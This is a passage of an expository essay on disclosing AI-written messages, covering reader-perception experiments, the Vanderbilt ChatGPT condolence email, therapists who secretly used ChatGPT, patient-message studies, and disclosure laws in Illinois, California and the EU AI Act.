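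The experiment probably overstates what a typical sender would lose by disclosing AI use. Participants heard that Alex hadn't changed a word of the AI's message, which is the most extreme form of ghostwriting. Zhu and Molnar cite a study by Glikson and Asscher in which AI help made apologies seem less sincere and harder to accept. The effect was smaller when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. The researchers, not Alex, also told participants about the AI, so Alex got no credit for admitting it. Claessens and colleagues' results suggest that such credit wouldn't fully make up for using AI.

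Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, ran five experiments with colleagues in which hundreds of people imagined sending loved ones messages such as birthday cards and love letters. In PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, they report that people felt guiltier about sending AI-written messages than about writing their own. They attribute this to a "source-credit discrepancy", which arises when a person takes credit for words they didn't write.

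Two comparisons support that explanation. People felt no guilt about sending a greeting card with a printed verse, since everyone knows the sender didn't write it. But they felt as guilty about sending a message that a friend had secretly written for them as about sending one written by AI. In the Taylor experiment, too, secret help from a person was no better than help from AI.

In the Associated Press story on ABC News, Hass said that people who had used AI before felt just as guilty as those who hadn't. Both groups were imagining the situation, though, and may feel less guilty when they are tired and a friend is waiting for an answer. Guilt also doesn't stop many people from using AI, given how many of Zhu and Molnar's participants had recently used a chatbot for messages.

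If Hass and colleagues are right about the cause of the guilt, telling the recipient about the AI should relieve it, because the sender would no longer be taking credit for the words. But the sender would then face the penalty that Zhu and Molnar measured, so some senders may prefer to live with the guilt and not disclose.

### Learning about the AI after reading

Most of these experiments compared people who knew about the AI with others who didn't. In real life, a person often first believes her friend wrote the message and later learns about the AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) imitated that order with 261 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site.

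Each participant read four texts and rated the author after each one. The participant then saw what percentage of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, with those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. The percentages were fictional, because GPT-4o had written every text. The 18 texts ranged from an encyclopedia entry to an apology, a thank-you letter and a letter of encouragement to a friend in hospital.

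Ratings of the author generally fell after the notice, and fell further as the stated percentage rose. Letters and emails to another person did worst. On seven-point scales, ratings of how caring the author seemed fell about half a point more per question than for factual writing, and ratings of trustworthiness fell about a third of a point more. Perceived competence fell less for these letters than for factual texts, perhaps because people don't expect a personal letter to show expertise. This matches the difference Claessens and colleagues found between personal and practical tasks.

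Some readers objected to even a small amount of AI. One, told that AI had written or edited 10% of the apology, doubted its sincerity. Another, told that AI was responsible for 30% of the hospital letter, wrote, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice." But the most common kind of comment across all the texts was that AI had played an acceptable supporting role. About two-thirds of those comments came from people who were told that AI's share was below 50%. Participants who were better at using and recognising AI tended to lower their ratings of the author less.

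Some of Nakano and colleagues' participants thought better of the author after hearing that AI had written none of the text. Zhu and Molnar found no such benefit from saying that Alex had written every word. The results may differ because Nakano and colleagues' participants had been thinking about AI since the notice on their first text, and so were pleased to learn that the author was human. A friend who adds "I wrote this myself" might impress someone who already suspects AI, but anyone else may wonder why he brought it up.

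Discovering the AI use was much gentler in the study than it often is in real life. Participants had known the fictional author for a few minutes, learned the truth from a neutral notice, and hadn't replied to the letter or kept it. They also rated the same author before and after the notice, which made the researchers' aim fairly obvious and may have exaggerated the changes.

### Discovery in real relationships

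Wang and Luppi examine 131 public accounts of AI use between real partners, 26 of them from people who received the messages. One woman had opened up to a man about her feelings and then found that his answers were AI-generated. She felt "tricked and betrayed". Another partner wanted at least "a LITTLE soul" in an apology. Wang and Luppi write that for people like these, the discovery changes the meaning of the whole earlier exchange.

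Signal diagnosticity explains part of this. The wife who learned that ChatGPT had written her husband's cards and apologies had presumably taken each one as a little more evidence that he loved her, and she lost all of that evidence at once. That loss alone would only return her to what she believed before the messages arrived. But her husband had also let her believe something false for months, which is new evidence about his honesty. Khadpe and colleagues' experiments don't measure the effect of finding out later, because John's label told participants about the AI straight away.

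Wang and Luppi coined the term "covert triad" for the arrangement before it is discovered. They draw on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that a third person changes a relationship between two people because that person can mediate between them, take sides or keep secrets. Both partners know about a couple's therapist, but when a man secretly asks ChatGPT what his partner meant and how to answer, she thinks only the two of them are involved. Simmel also held that intimacy depends on what two people show only to each other. On that view, her private message becomes less intimate when he shows it to ChatGPT, even if he never sends her anything ChatGPT wrote.

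Users who claim the feeling in an AI-written apology as their own say the apology is real if they mean it. Khadpe and colleagues' participants were often willing to think of John that way, but real partners were less forgiving. Wang and Luppi suggest that in romance an apology does more than report regret, because the person apologising also has to face the one he hurt and find something to say. If so, a husband can truly feel regret and still have left part of the apology to the AI.

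One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but the discovery led to some difficult conversations, and she came to see his use of it as a sign that he cared. Wang and Luppi think reactions depend less on the AI use itself than on whether the partner sees it as care or as handing off something the sender should have said personally. They also cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which AI use lowered the apparent effort and authenticity of a message, and a short disclosure from the sender only partly made up for this.

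Negative reactions far outnumber positive ones in these accounts, but we can't infer from this how most partners react. Wang and Luppi chose accounts for their variety and detail, and found some of them with search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me". They say this probably over-represents secret and disputed use. Partners who didn't mind had little reason to post about it, and the accounts can't include the reactions of partners who never found out.

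### AI advice as a sign of effort

Most of the 26 people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* took a much kinder view, and thought that someone who consulted AI about how to talk to them was making a real effort with the relationship. One said it would show that the other person took their conversation seriously. Another, Kelly, had discovered that her mother was asking AI how to communicate with her, and almost cried because her mother was trying so hard to get closer. A few disagreed, including one who called it a shortcut in getting to know someone.

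The interviewees had good reason to be sympathetic, because they had all used AI in the same way. The researchers recruited them through social media posts and other participants. They were aged 19 to 30, and 21 of the 26 were Chinese. Kelly described something that had happened to her, but others said how they would feel if it happened to them. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only people who use AI for advice, and recommend including recipients in future work.

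The interviews also concern AI-guided communication, in which the sender still chooses the words. The interviewees asked AI to explain a quarrel or suggest an approach, but generally disliked using its wording in close relationships because it sounded like a machine. Their views therefore don't contradict the finding that people think less of a sender who has a message ghostwritten. Many of them might have been as disappointed by an AI-revised message as the Taylor participants were.

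Both groups seem to be judging effort. Asking AI why a daughter sounds upset, thinking about the answer and then writing to her takes more work than replying right away, while having AI write the reply usually takes less. Kelly might have felt differently if she had seen only an "AI-assisted" label on one of her mother's texts, without knowing what her mother had asked.

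## Vanderbilt's condolence email and therapists who used ChatGPT

Deans and therapists give support as part of their jobs. Students expect a dean to write to them after a tragedy, and clients pay a therapist to listen and respond. In February 2023, two deans at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a mass shooting and disclosed in a note that the message came from ChatGPT. Students were angry that the deans had used it at all. In 2025, a journalist described clients who discovered that their therapists had used ChatGPT without telling them.

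### The email from Peabody College

A gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University in February 2023. On 16 February, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion (EDI) at Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, emailed the college about the shooting. The email called "the recent Michigan shootings" a "tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other", according to CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*. Most of the rest was about building a safe and inclusive campus through respect and understanding.

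The email had little to do with its readers or the event. It referred to more than one shooting, but only one had taken place, as the student newspaper The Vanderbilt Hustler pointed out in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). The body of the email mentioned Peabody once and nothing else specific to Vanderbilt. It also didn't name any campus service that a distressed student could contact, according to The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*, which cites The Washington Post.

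A credit in small print near the signatures read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023". The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) names three signers: Nicole Joseph, an associate dean; Hasina Mohyuddin, an assistant dean; and Chenxi Zhu, a graduate student. Academics use "personal communication" to cite private letters and conversations that readers can't look up, so the signers seem to have treated ChatGPT as a source to credit.

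This was better disclosure than Koko's label in some ways, because it named the model and came from the senders themselves. But "paraphrase" could mean rethinking every sentence or changing a few words. Joseph Sexton, a senior at Peabody, complained to the Hustler that nobody could tell what the senders had paraphrased, and that such a citation would lose marks in any class he had taken.

### Students' reactions and the apology

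Laith Kayat, a senior from Michigan whose younger sister attended Michigan State, called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting". He saw "a sick and twisted irony to making a computer write your message about community". Samuel Lu, a sophomore, found it hard to take the message seriously because the people who sent it hadn't bothered to express their own "genuine thoughts and feelings". Both objected to the lack of effort, as did participants in the experiments on friends.

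Jackson Davis, another senior, was disappointed but less surprised. He thought universities everywhere put out empty statements, and called this one a "mask-off moment". In his view, the use of ChatGPT had only revealed how little thought usually goes into such messages.

Joseph apologised by email the next evening. She called using ChatGPT "poor judgment" and wrote that generating a message for the community in a time of sorrow "contradicts the values that characterize Peabody College". A university spokesperson told the Hustler that Vanderbilt does not use ChatGPT or other AI systems to generate messages. This can only have described the university's usual practice, since one of its offices had just done so.

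On 18 February, the college's dean, Camilla Benbow, announced that Joseph and Mohyuddin would temporarily step back from their positions while her office reviewed what had happened. In her email, quoted in The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans to temporarily step back following ChatGPT-crafted message* (2023), Benbow said the message had not gone through the college's usual review and that senior administrators had not known about it. She was troubled that it "so missed the crucial need for personal connection and empathy".

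Both deans returned on 11 April. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans Nicole Joseph, Hasina Mohyuddin reinstated after utilizing ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Benbow as confident that the college had "addressed the issues". She gave no details, citing the privacy of employment matters. Lu, who had criticised the email in February, now called it a careless mistake and thought further suspension would serve no purpose.

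### What the note achieved

Without the note, students would probably not have learned that ChatGPT was used to write the email. The plural "shootings" might have made a careful reader suspicious, but if Davis is right, a bland statement from a university office would not have surprised anyone. Because of the note, students could object, ask who had approved the email and get an apology.

Disclosing the use of ChatGPT didn't make it any more acceptable to students. Sexton said the email felt wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel". A more precise label wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that. The signers had met any duty to volunteer that they used ChatGPT, but students thought they also had a duty to write the message themselves, and disclosing that they hadn't doesn't excuse it.

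A fuller note explaining why the signers turned to ChatGPT and which thoughts were theirs might have helped with critics whose objections were less absolute. But the email would still have offered grieving students general advice on inclusion and no phone number, and we can't tell how much of the anger came from those faults. If the same three people had written an equally impersonal email themselves, students might have ignored it or complained about it for other reasons.

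The case also gives other offices a reason to leave out the disclosure note. Joseph and Mohyuddin lost their positions for almost two months after disclosing ChatGPT use that readers might never have noticed. In the statements the Hustler quotes, Joseph regretted using ChatGPT and Benbow objected to the skipped review and the lack of empathy, but neither criticized the note. Still, an administrator could avoid the same trouble either by writing the next condolence personally or by using ChatGPT without disclosing it.

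Someone who expects to disclose AI use may be more careful about when to use it. If the signers had pictured Kayat reading the disclosure, they might have written the email themselves. A firm expectation of disclosure could therefore reduce AI ghostwriting even when no reader sees a label, though only among people who intend to comply.

The admission also cast doubt on other messages. The Hustler ran the EDI email through a detection tool from OpenAI, along with Joseph's apology and an earlier email about the shooting from the dean of students, G. L. Black. The tool rated the EDI email as likely AI-generated, Black's as unlikely and the apology as very unlikely. The two low ratings offered little reassurance, since OpenAI said the tool flagged only 26% of AI-written text as likely AI-generated. Sexton wondered whether the university would automate its message if a Vanderbilt student died.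 Reporters had checked two unlabelled emails because of one labelled one, a kind of authorship spillover that PeerPen's participants had predicted.

### Therapists whose clients found out

Laurie Clarke's *Therapists are secretly using ChatGPT. Clients are triggered.* (2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, describes three clients, including Clarke, who discovered that their therapists had used AI.

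During an online session with a poor connection, Declan, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles, suggested that he and his therapist turn off their cameras. The therapist accidentally shared his screen instead, and Declan watched him type what Declan was saying into ChatGPT and pick out parts of its answers to use. Too shocked to object, Declan began presenting ChatGPT's suggestions as his own insights, and the therapist agreed with them. When Declan raised it at the next session, the therapist cried. He said he had felt they were no longer making progress and had started looking for answers elsewhere. Declan, who still had to pay for the session, compared the conversation to a strange breakup.

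Hope, 25, messaged her therapist about the death of her dog. The reply was consoling, but the therapist had left a line from the AI at the top: "Here's a more human, heartfelt version with a gentle, conversational tone." Hope was surprised and confused, and then felt betrayed. She had gone to therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people. Her therapist apologised and said she had asked AI to help her express the right feeling because she had never had a pet.

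Clarke had no such proof at first. An email from her own therapist was longer and more polished than usual, and the care it seemed to show pleased her. Then she noticed a different font, a number of dashes and point-by-point replies to her email, and she became disappointed and mistrustful. The therapist confirmed that she had used AI, but said she only used it to dictate longer emails. Clarke still couldn't tell whose sentiments she had read, or whether her therapist had pasted her private email into ChatGPT.

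Clarke's reaction fits the correlation Rubin and colleagues found, in which suspicion of AI help goes with a lower opinion of the reply. The correlation couldn't show which came first, but Clarke liked the email before she suspected anything, so at least in her case the suspicion preceded the disappointment.

The therapists used AI in different ways. Hope's therapist used it to ghostwrite, while Clarke's may only have had a model tidy up her dictation. Declan's therapist got ideas from ChatGPT and spoke the words himself, much as the interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* did with friends and family. Most of those interviewees said that asking AI for advice shows effort. He could have said the same, since he was looking for a way to help a client after running out of ideas.

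Being bad with words is a weaker excuse for a therapist than for a friend. A person can struggle with that and still be a good friend, but clients pay therapists partly for knowing what to say. So even the kindest explanation for using AI gives clients reason to doubt the service.

Both therapists could have given an honest reply that might have served the client better. Hope's therapist could have written that she had never had a pet and asked what the dog had been like. Declan's could have told him that they seemed stuck, which is useful for a client and therapist to discuss. In each case, using ChatGPT hid a limit that the client could have learned about without much harm. When the clients discovered its use, they learned about the limit and also that it had been hidden from them.

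Declan's and Hope's accounts, like those that Wang and Luppi collected, can't show how most people would react, since both had posted about their experiences on Reddit. They also don't show how clients would respond to a therapist who asked before using ChatGPT.

### Professional advice on telling clients

Professional bodies broadly agree that therapists should tell clients about AI use, but they are less specific about ordinary messages. The American Psychiatric Association advises physicians to be transparent with patients about how they use AI, because patients expect honesty from doctors (*APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*).

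The American Psychological Association, a separate body with the same initials, has guidance for psychologists. Its *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) stresses patient safety, privacy, equity and competence. The association's *Companion Checklist* (2026), for psychologists choosing an AI tool, includes a question on whether the tool comes with guidance on informed consent or a sample form. The checklist is useful to someone buying a product for a practice, but a therapist who opens ChatGPT during a session has probably not completed it.

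In *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a work group in the association's psychotherapy division, the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, goes further. It says patients are entitled to "meaningful disclosure" of how therapists use AI in their care and "a genuine opportunity to decline", which comes close to informed consent. The report is not the association's policy, however. According to one of its chapters, the association still has no formal guidelines on AI, only a brief advisory and a guidance document.

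The most detailed advice comes from a state government. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), by Alice Schwarze and Zachary Boyd, matches what a therapist should tell clients to what the AI does:

| Use of AI | What the therapist should do |
|---|---|
| Recording or transcribing sessions, or having the client talk to a bot after intake | Explain the benefits, risks and data practices, and get consent that the client can withdraw |
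| Writing notes for the client's record, proposing individual treatment, or running an intake bot | Explain the benefits, risks and data practices, and respond if the client objects |
| Contributing to documentation or communication | Disclose it, for example in a signature or a note before or after the text |

None of the three clients lived in Utah, but its categories help compare their cases. Hope's message and Clarke's email belong in the last row, where a line of disclosure is enough. Declan's case is harder to place. His therapist was getting suggestions for treating him, which fits the middle row, but was also typing his words into ChatGPT as he spoke. That is close to transcribing the session, for which Utah advises consent.

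Schwarze and Boyd suggest that disclosure in messages could resemble an automated email signature, but a client couldn't tell from a general notice under every email whether AI had written the one about her dog. Their alternative, naming the tool in a sentence before the text, is more exact. With it, Hope would also have known before reading the words of sympathy that they came from a model.

They follow their own advice by disclosing, in a note at the end of the letter, that they used Google Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to prepare it and reviewed or revised everything the models produced. Few readers are likely to mind, because people don't usually read a guidance letter for evidence that its writers care about them.

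The Australian Psychological Society's *Use AI in practice new APS practice guidelines* makes psychologists fully responsible for anything AI produces in their service. So a therapist who sends an insensitive AI-written reply can't blame the model, even if they disclosed to the client that AI wrote it.

The psychotherapy work group advises therapists to reason independently before consulting a model, and to analyse its output critically instead of lightly editing it. PeerPen interviewees also favoured writing first. Hope's therapist evidently checked the reply so quickly that she missed its first line.

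### Confidences pasted into a model

A therapist who tells a client about using AI may still not be allowed to share the client's words with an AI company. The US health privacy law HIPAA generally requires providers to have a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient information on their behalf, committing the company to protect that information. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy warns that many widely used general-purpose AI platforms explicitly disclaim HIPAA compliance.

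Schwarze and Boyd advise therapists to find out what data an AI provider collects, how long it keeps them and whether it shares or sells them. They say therapists should not use a tool if its provider won't sign an agreement, and that a claim that the product is "HIPAA certified" does not replace one. If a client changes her mind about the use of AI, they advise the therapist to stop using it promptly and tell her that the company may still hold what it has already received.

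Removing a client's name doesn't necessarily protect their privacy. The work group calls de-identification a minimum standard and notes that the details that make a case worth analysing often make the person recognisable. A therapist could ask how to console someone whose dog has died without revealing anything about Hope. Declan's session would have been much harder to disguise, because the therapist wanted help with what Declan was saying at that moment.

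### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors also use AI models to answer patients, mainly because the messages patients send through online portals have become a heavy burden. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested how disclosure affects patients' views of such replies. Between October and December 2023, they sent a survey to 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded.

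The researchers asked each participant to read up to three exchanges with a doctor, one a week, about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. Physicians had checked the model's replies and changed very little. Participants saw a statement that a human had written the reply, a statement that AI had, or no statement. The researchers combined topic, author and disclosure at random (3 × 2 × 3 = 18 versions), so some of the statements were false. This is Yin and colleagues' crossed design with a third group, who were told nothing about the author.

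| What varied | Version | Satisfied with the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Actual author | GPT-3.5 | 85.0% |
| | Physicians | 75.6% |
| Stated author | Human | 82.0% |
| | None stated | 81.0% |
| | AI | 78.0% |

On a five-point scale, the model's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for the participant felt. The AI statement lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human statement and by 0.09 compared with no statement. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the statement's effect depended on who had actually written the reply.

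If we simply add the two effects, a model's reply with a statement that AI wrote it would score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply with a statement that a human wrote it (0.30 − 0.13), and about 0.21 points higher than a physician's reply with no statement (0.30 − 0.09). A clinic that used these drafts and told patients would therefore lose less than half of the gain in satisfaction.

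Messages with no statement about who wrote them got nearly the same ratings as messages labeled as written by a human, and the small difference was not significant. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise. Zhu and Molnar found the same for emails from a friend. A clinic that says nothing about AI drafts therefore gets about the same benefit as one that falsely claims a doctor wrote them.

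The model's lead may come partly from length, since its replies tended to be longer and more detailed than those of the physicians, who wrote as they normally would. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* also found that readers were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' replies. Satisfaction was related to the length of the clinicians' replies but not to the length of the AI's, and the paper concluded that extreme brevity could be lowering satisfaction. Doctors with more time to write might close some of the gap without using a model.

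The penalty for disclosure was small compared with the anger at Vanderbilt, likely in part because patients mostly wanted information. A reply to a refill request doesn't need to show that the doctor cares, and a correct answer is useful whoever drafted it. The message about a possible cancer finding is closer to a condolence. Disclosing AI use did no detectably greater harm there, but Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to show a difference.

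The participants had also volunteered to give the health system feedback, their median age was 57, and most had college degrees. They had little at stake, since they were only imagining being the patient of a doctor they had never met, and nobody had misled them for months. The experiment therefore measured the drawbacks of telling patients about AI use at the time, but not those of patients finding out later.

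In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. The most popular, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It names the doctor as the author and doesn't mention AI. That would have been misleading in this experiment, because GPT-3.5 wrote the replies and physicians barely changed them. The research team had drafted all five statements to disclose the AI while keeping patients comfortable, and those aims can conflict. The ranking also doesn't show how many patients wanted to be told at all.

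Cavalier and colleagues nevertheless favour telling patients. They argue that the source of medical information is relevant to a patient's care, and that doctors already have more power than patients and shouldn't add to it by hiding how they work. They also discuss the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's objection that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. The objection is stronger against explaining how a model works than against saying who wrote a message, because a patient who doesn't understand GPT-3.5 may still want to know whether her doctor read her question and wrote the answer.

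Clinics could also let each patient decide whether to be told about AI use, which the researchers consider ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. A clinic could ask once and record the answer. But this wouldn't let the patient decide whether a model drafts the replies, so someone who wanted only her doctor's own words would still need a way to refuse AI drafts.

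## Where the law requires disclosure or consent

Professional bodies can advise therapists to disclose AI use, but the law requires only some of what they advise. Suppose a woman writes that her mother has died and she has hardly slept since. Her message reaches a therapist in Illinois, a clinic in California, a volunteer on a peer-support platform and a friend. Each pastes it into a language model, gets the same reply and sends it unchanged: "I'm so sorry about your mother, and it's no wonder you can't sleep."

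Three laws matter most here. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) restricts how therapists use AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires a notice on some AI-generated messages to patients. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required several kinds of transparency since August 2026.

| Sender | Who must disclose, and to whom | Who must obtain consent, and from whom | Main provision |
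|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist in Illinois | Nobody, but the Act probably bars the therapist from using the draft | The therapist, from the client, if AI assists with a recorded or transcribed session | Illinois Act, sections 15 and 20 |
| Clinic in California | The clinic, to the patient, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message | Nobody | AB 3030 (Health and Safety Code, section 1339.75) |
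| Volunteer | Usually nobody; in the EU, perhaps the drafting tool's provider, to the support seeker, if volunteers don't properly review drafts | Nobody | Illinois Act, section 35; AI Act, Article 50(1) |
| Friend | Nobody | Nobody | AI Act, Article 2(10) |

Privacy law may separately restrict what the therapist, the clinic and the platform can paste into a model.

### A therapist in Illinois

The Illinois Act mainly limits the work that a licensed therapist can give to AI. It allows administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. It also allows "supplementary support", such as keeping records or finding referrals, as long as the task doesn't involve therapeutic communication. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. So a therapist may use AI to draft a message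 rescheduling a session, but apparently not one comforting a client.

The Act is better read as barring therapists from using AI to draft consoling messages to clients, even if they review the drafts. A therapist may use AI "only to the extent" that the use counts as administrative or supplementary support, and consoling a client is neither. A therapist could argue for a looser reading, in which whoever reads a draft and sends it is the one interacting with the client. The Act separately forbids AI to "directly interact" with clients in therapeutic communication, and the therapist could argue that "directly" would add little if AI could play no part in such communication. The therapist could also point out that the Act lets AI generate therapeutic recommendations if the therapist reviews and approves them.

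Neither reading gives the client a right to know about the AI. If the Act forbids the draft, disclosure doesn't make it lawful, and if the Act allows the draft, the therapist doesn't have to mention the AI. The Act therefore requires less disclosure than Utah advises therapists to make.

The consent rule applies when a therapist uses AI for supplementary support with a recorded or transcribed session. The therapist must first tell the client in writing about the AI and its specific purpose, and get written consent, which the client can later withdraw. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, so the kind of agreement Koko's users gave when they joined would not be enough. The rule would apply if the therapist had AI summarize a recording of the woman's session. It probably doesn't apply to a single message she typed herself, though if a therapist works entirely by text, the whole exchange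 might count as a transcribed session.

A therapist also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Asking a model how the woman is probably feeling could therefore break the law even if the therapist then wrote every word of the reply. These limits seem not to apply to psychiatrists, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

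### A clinic in California

AB 3030 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to disclose when they use generative AI to communicate with patients about "patient clinical information". A letter or email must begin with a prominent notice that AI generated it, and must explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout, and on a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and the end.

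Clinical information means information about the patient's health, not matters such as appointments and bills. The part of the sentence about the woman's sleep probably contains clinical information, but the part about her mother does not. A clinic that sent only "I'm so sorry about your mother" might owe no notice, although that may be the part she most wants to come from a person.

The clinic also owes no notice if a licensed or certified health care provider, not just an office manager, has read and reviewed the message. Legislators added this exception by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA AB3030*, was aimed at tools that generate responses for providers to use with patients, which is how many clinics would use a model.

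AB 3030's exception for messages that have been "read and reviewed" makes sense if the main danger is a wrong dose or a missed symptom. A qualified reader can catch the mistake and takes responsibility for the message by sending it. The exception also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts. But the law doesn't define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a record of the review or any changes to the draft. The law firm Sheppard Mullin warns on LexBlog that review could become a rubber stamp and give patients a false sense of security.

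A nurse who carefully reviews a draft can confirm that its medical facts are right and that its words of comfort are accurate and tactful. But the patient may take the words of comfort as evidence that the nurse thought about her and found those words, and reviewing the draft doesn't make that true. Without a notice, the patient will probably assume it is, as Cavalier and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

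Because the exception covers messages a clinician has reviewed, a patient who sees the notice can infer that probably no clinician has read the message.

State licensing authorities enforce AB 3030, which does not itself give patients a right to sue. It probably doesn't cover a psychologist who practices alone, because it lists health facilities, clinics and the offices of physicians. A psychologist employed by a clinic could rely on the exception. The Medical Board of California (2026) has pointed out that the Medical Practice Act, the state's main law on doctors, does not itself require them to tell patients about AI.

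Another California law, AB 489, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits AI systems from implying that their care or advice comes from a licensed person. That would cover a chatbot that signed its own replies "Dr. T.", but the law applies less clearly to a drafting tool when a real doctor approves and signs the draft.

California nearly regulated therapists' use of AI too. SB 903 passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill might not have helped a client who wanted to know who wrote a message. Staff of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, concluded in their *Bill Analysis* (2026) that the July version required consent only for recording and transcribing.

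The board also reported "a few" complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year. One concerned a therapist who used AI to guide interactions with a client during a session, much as Declan's therapist had done. Another therapist had used AI to write notes after the client refused consent, and a third had accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into a model. Clients can complain only about AI use they discover, and those who receive a ghostwritten message may never suspect it.

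### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes, such as a clinic that uses ChatGPT to write to patients. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what Article 50 requires of each. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

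| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do | Does it cover the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Ensure that people dealing directly with an AI system know it | Not if a person properly reviews and sends it |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Yes, when the model produces it |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | No, these systems use biometric data such as faces |
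| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deep fakes, and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | No, it is a private message |

The Digital Omnibus amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before these duties began to apply on 2 August. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that, of the transparency duties, the amendment delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market. Providers of those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

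The marking duty comes closest to covering AI ghostwriting. It exempts spelling and grammar correction, light polishing and translation, but applies when a model's rewrite changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Writing a whole condolence message goes well beyond such a rewrite.

The woman would not see a machine-readable mark in the message, and would learn about the model only if she ran the text through a detection tool. Most people wouldn't, since they rarely suspect AI when nobody mentions it. Even if she did, the tool may not find a mark. Some providers hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which is hard to detect in one short sentence, and any data attached to the text is lost if the sender retypes it.

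The duties that require a visible notice don't apply to the sentence. Article 50(4) covers text only if it is published, meaning open to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers. The Commission gives private correspondence, even for professional purposes, as an example of unpublished text. Article 50 would therefore allow a European therapist or clinic to send the sentence without telling the woman about the model. If the clinic instead sent it as a recording in a doctor's cloned voice, it would probably need a label as a deep fake, which the Act defines as an image, audio or video.

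The Commission's guidelines set a stricter standard for human review than California does, but that standard applies to published text. A knowledgeable person must deliberately examine the substance, and cursory approval doesn't count. For private messages, the guidelines mention only outputs that humans have "properly reviewed and sent".

Violating Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

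### A volunteer and the platform

The Illinois Act exempts peer support but defines it more narrowly than people usually do. Peer supporters must have "lived experience of mental health conditions" or of recovery from substance use. A volunteer who has lost a mother but has never had a mental health condition doesn't clearly qualify, although that volunteer may understand the woman best. Without the exemption, the Act's application would depend on whether the volunteer is providing therapy, which it defines to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. That wording leaves some room to treat a kind reply on a forum as unlicensed therapy, though that would be a strange result.

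AB 3030 doesn't apply to the volunteer either, unless the platform is part of a clinic or another health care organization that the law covers. Research rules could require consent if the platform tested its drafts in a federally funded study, but Koko apparently did not do this.

Under European law, the duty to disclose depends more on what the volunteer does. If the volunteer properly reviews the draft and sends it, the support seeker is dealing with a person, and Article 50(1) requires no notice. But the Commission warns that the "mere possibility" of human review must not become a way around the duty. On a platform where volunteers routinely send drafts unread, support seekers could in effect be dealing directly with an AI. The drafting tool's provider would then have to make sure they know this. The provider could be the platform itself, if it adapted an existing model and offered the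 result under its own name, as Koko did with GPT-3.

The notice would also have to be clear. The Commission does not consider it enough to disclose AI only in terms and conditions, to refer vaguely to an "assistant", or to announce that services on a website use AI. Koko's label would probably be insufficient too. If a system is likely to interact with children, as Koko's was, the notice must also be easy for them to understand.

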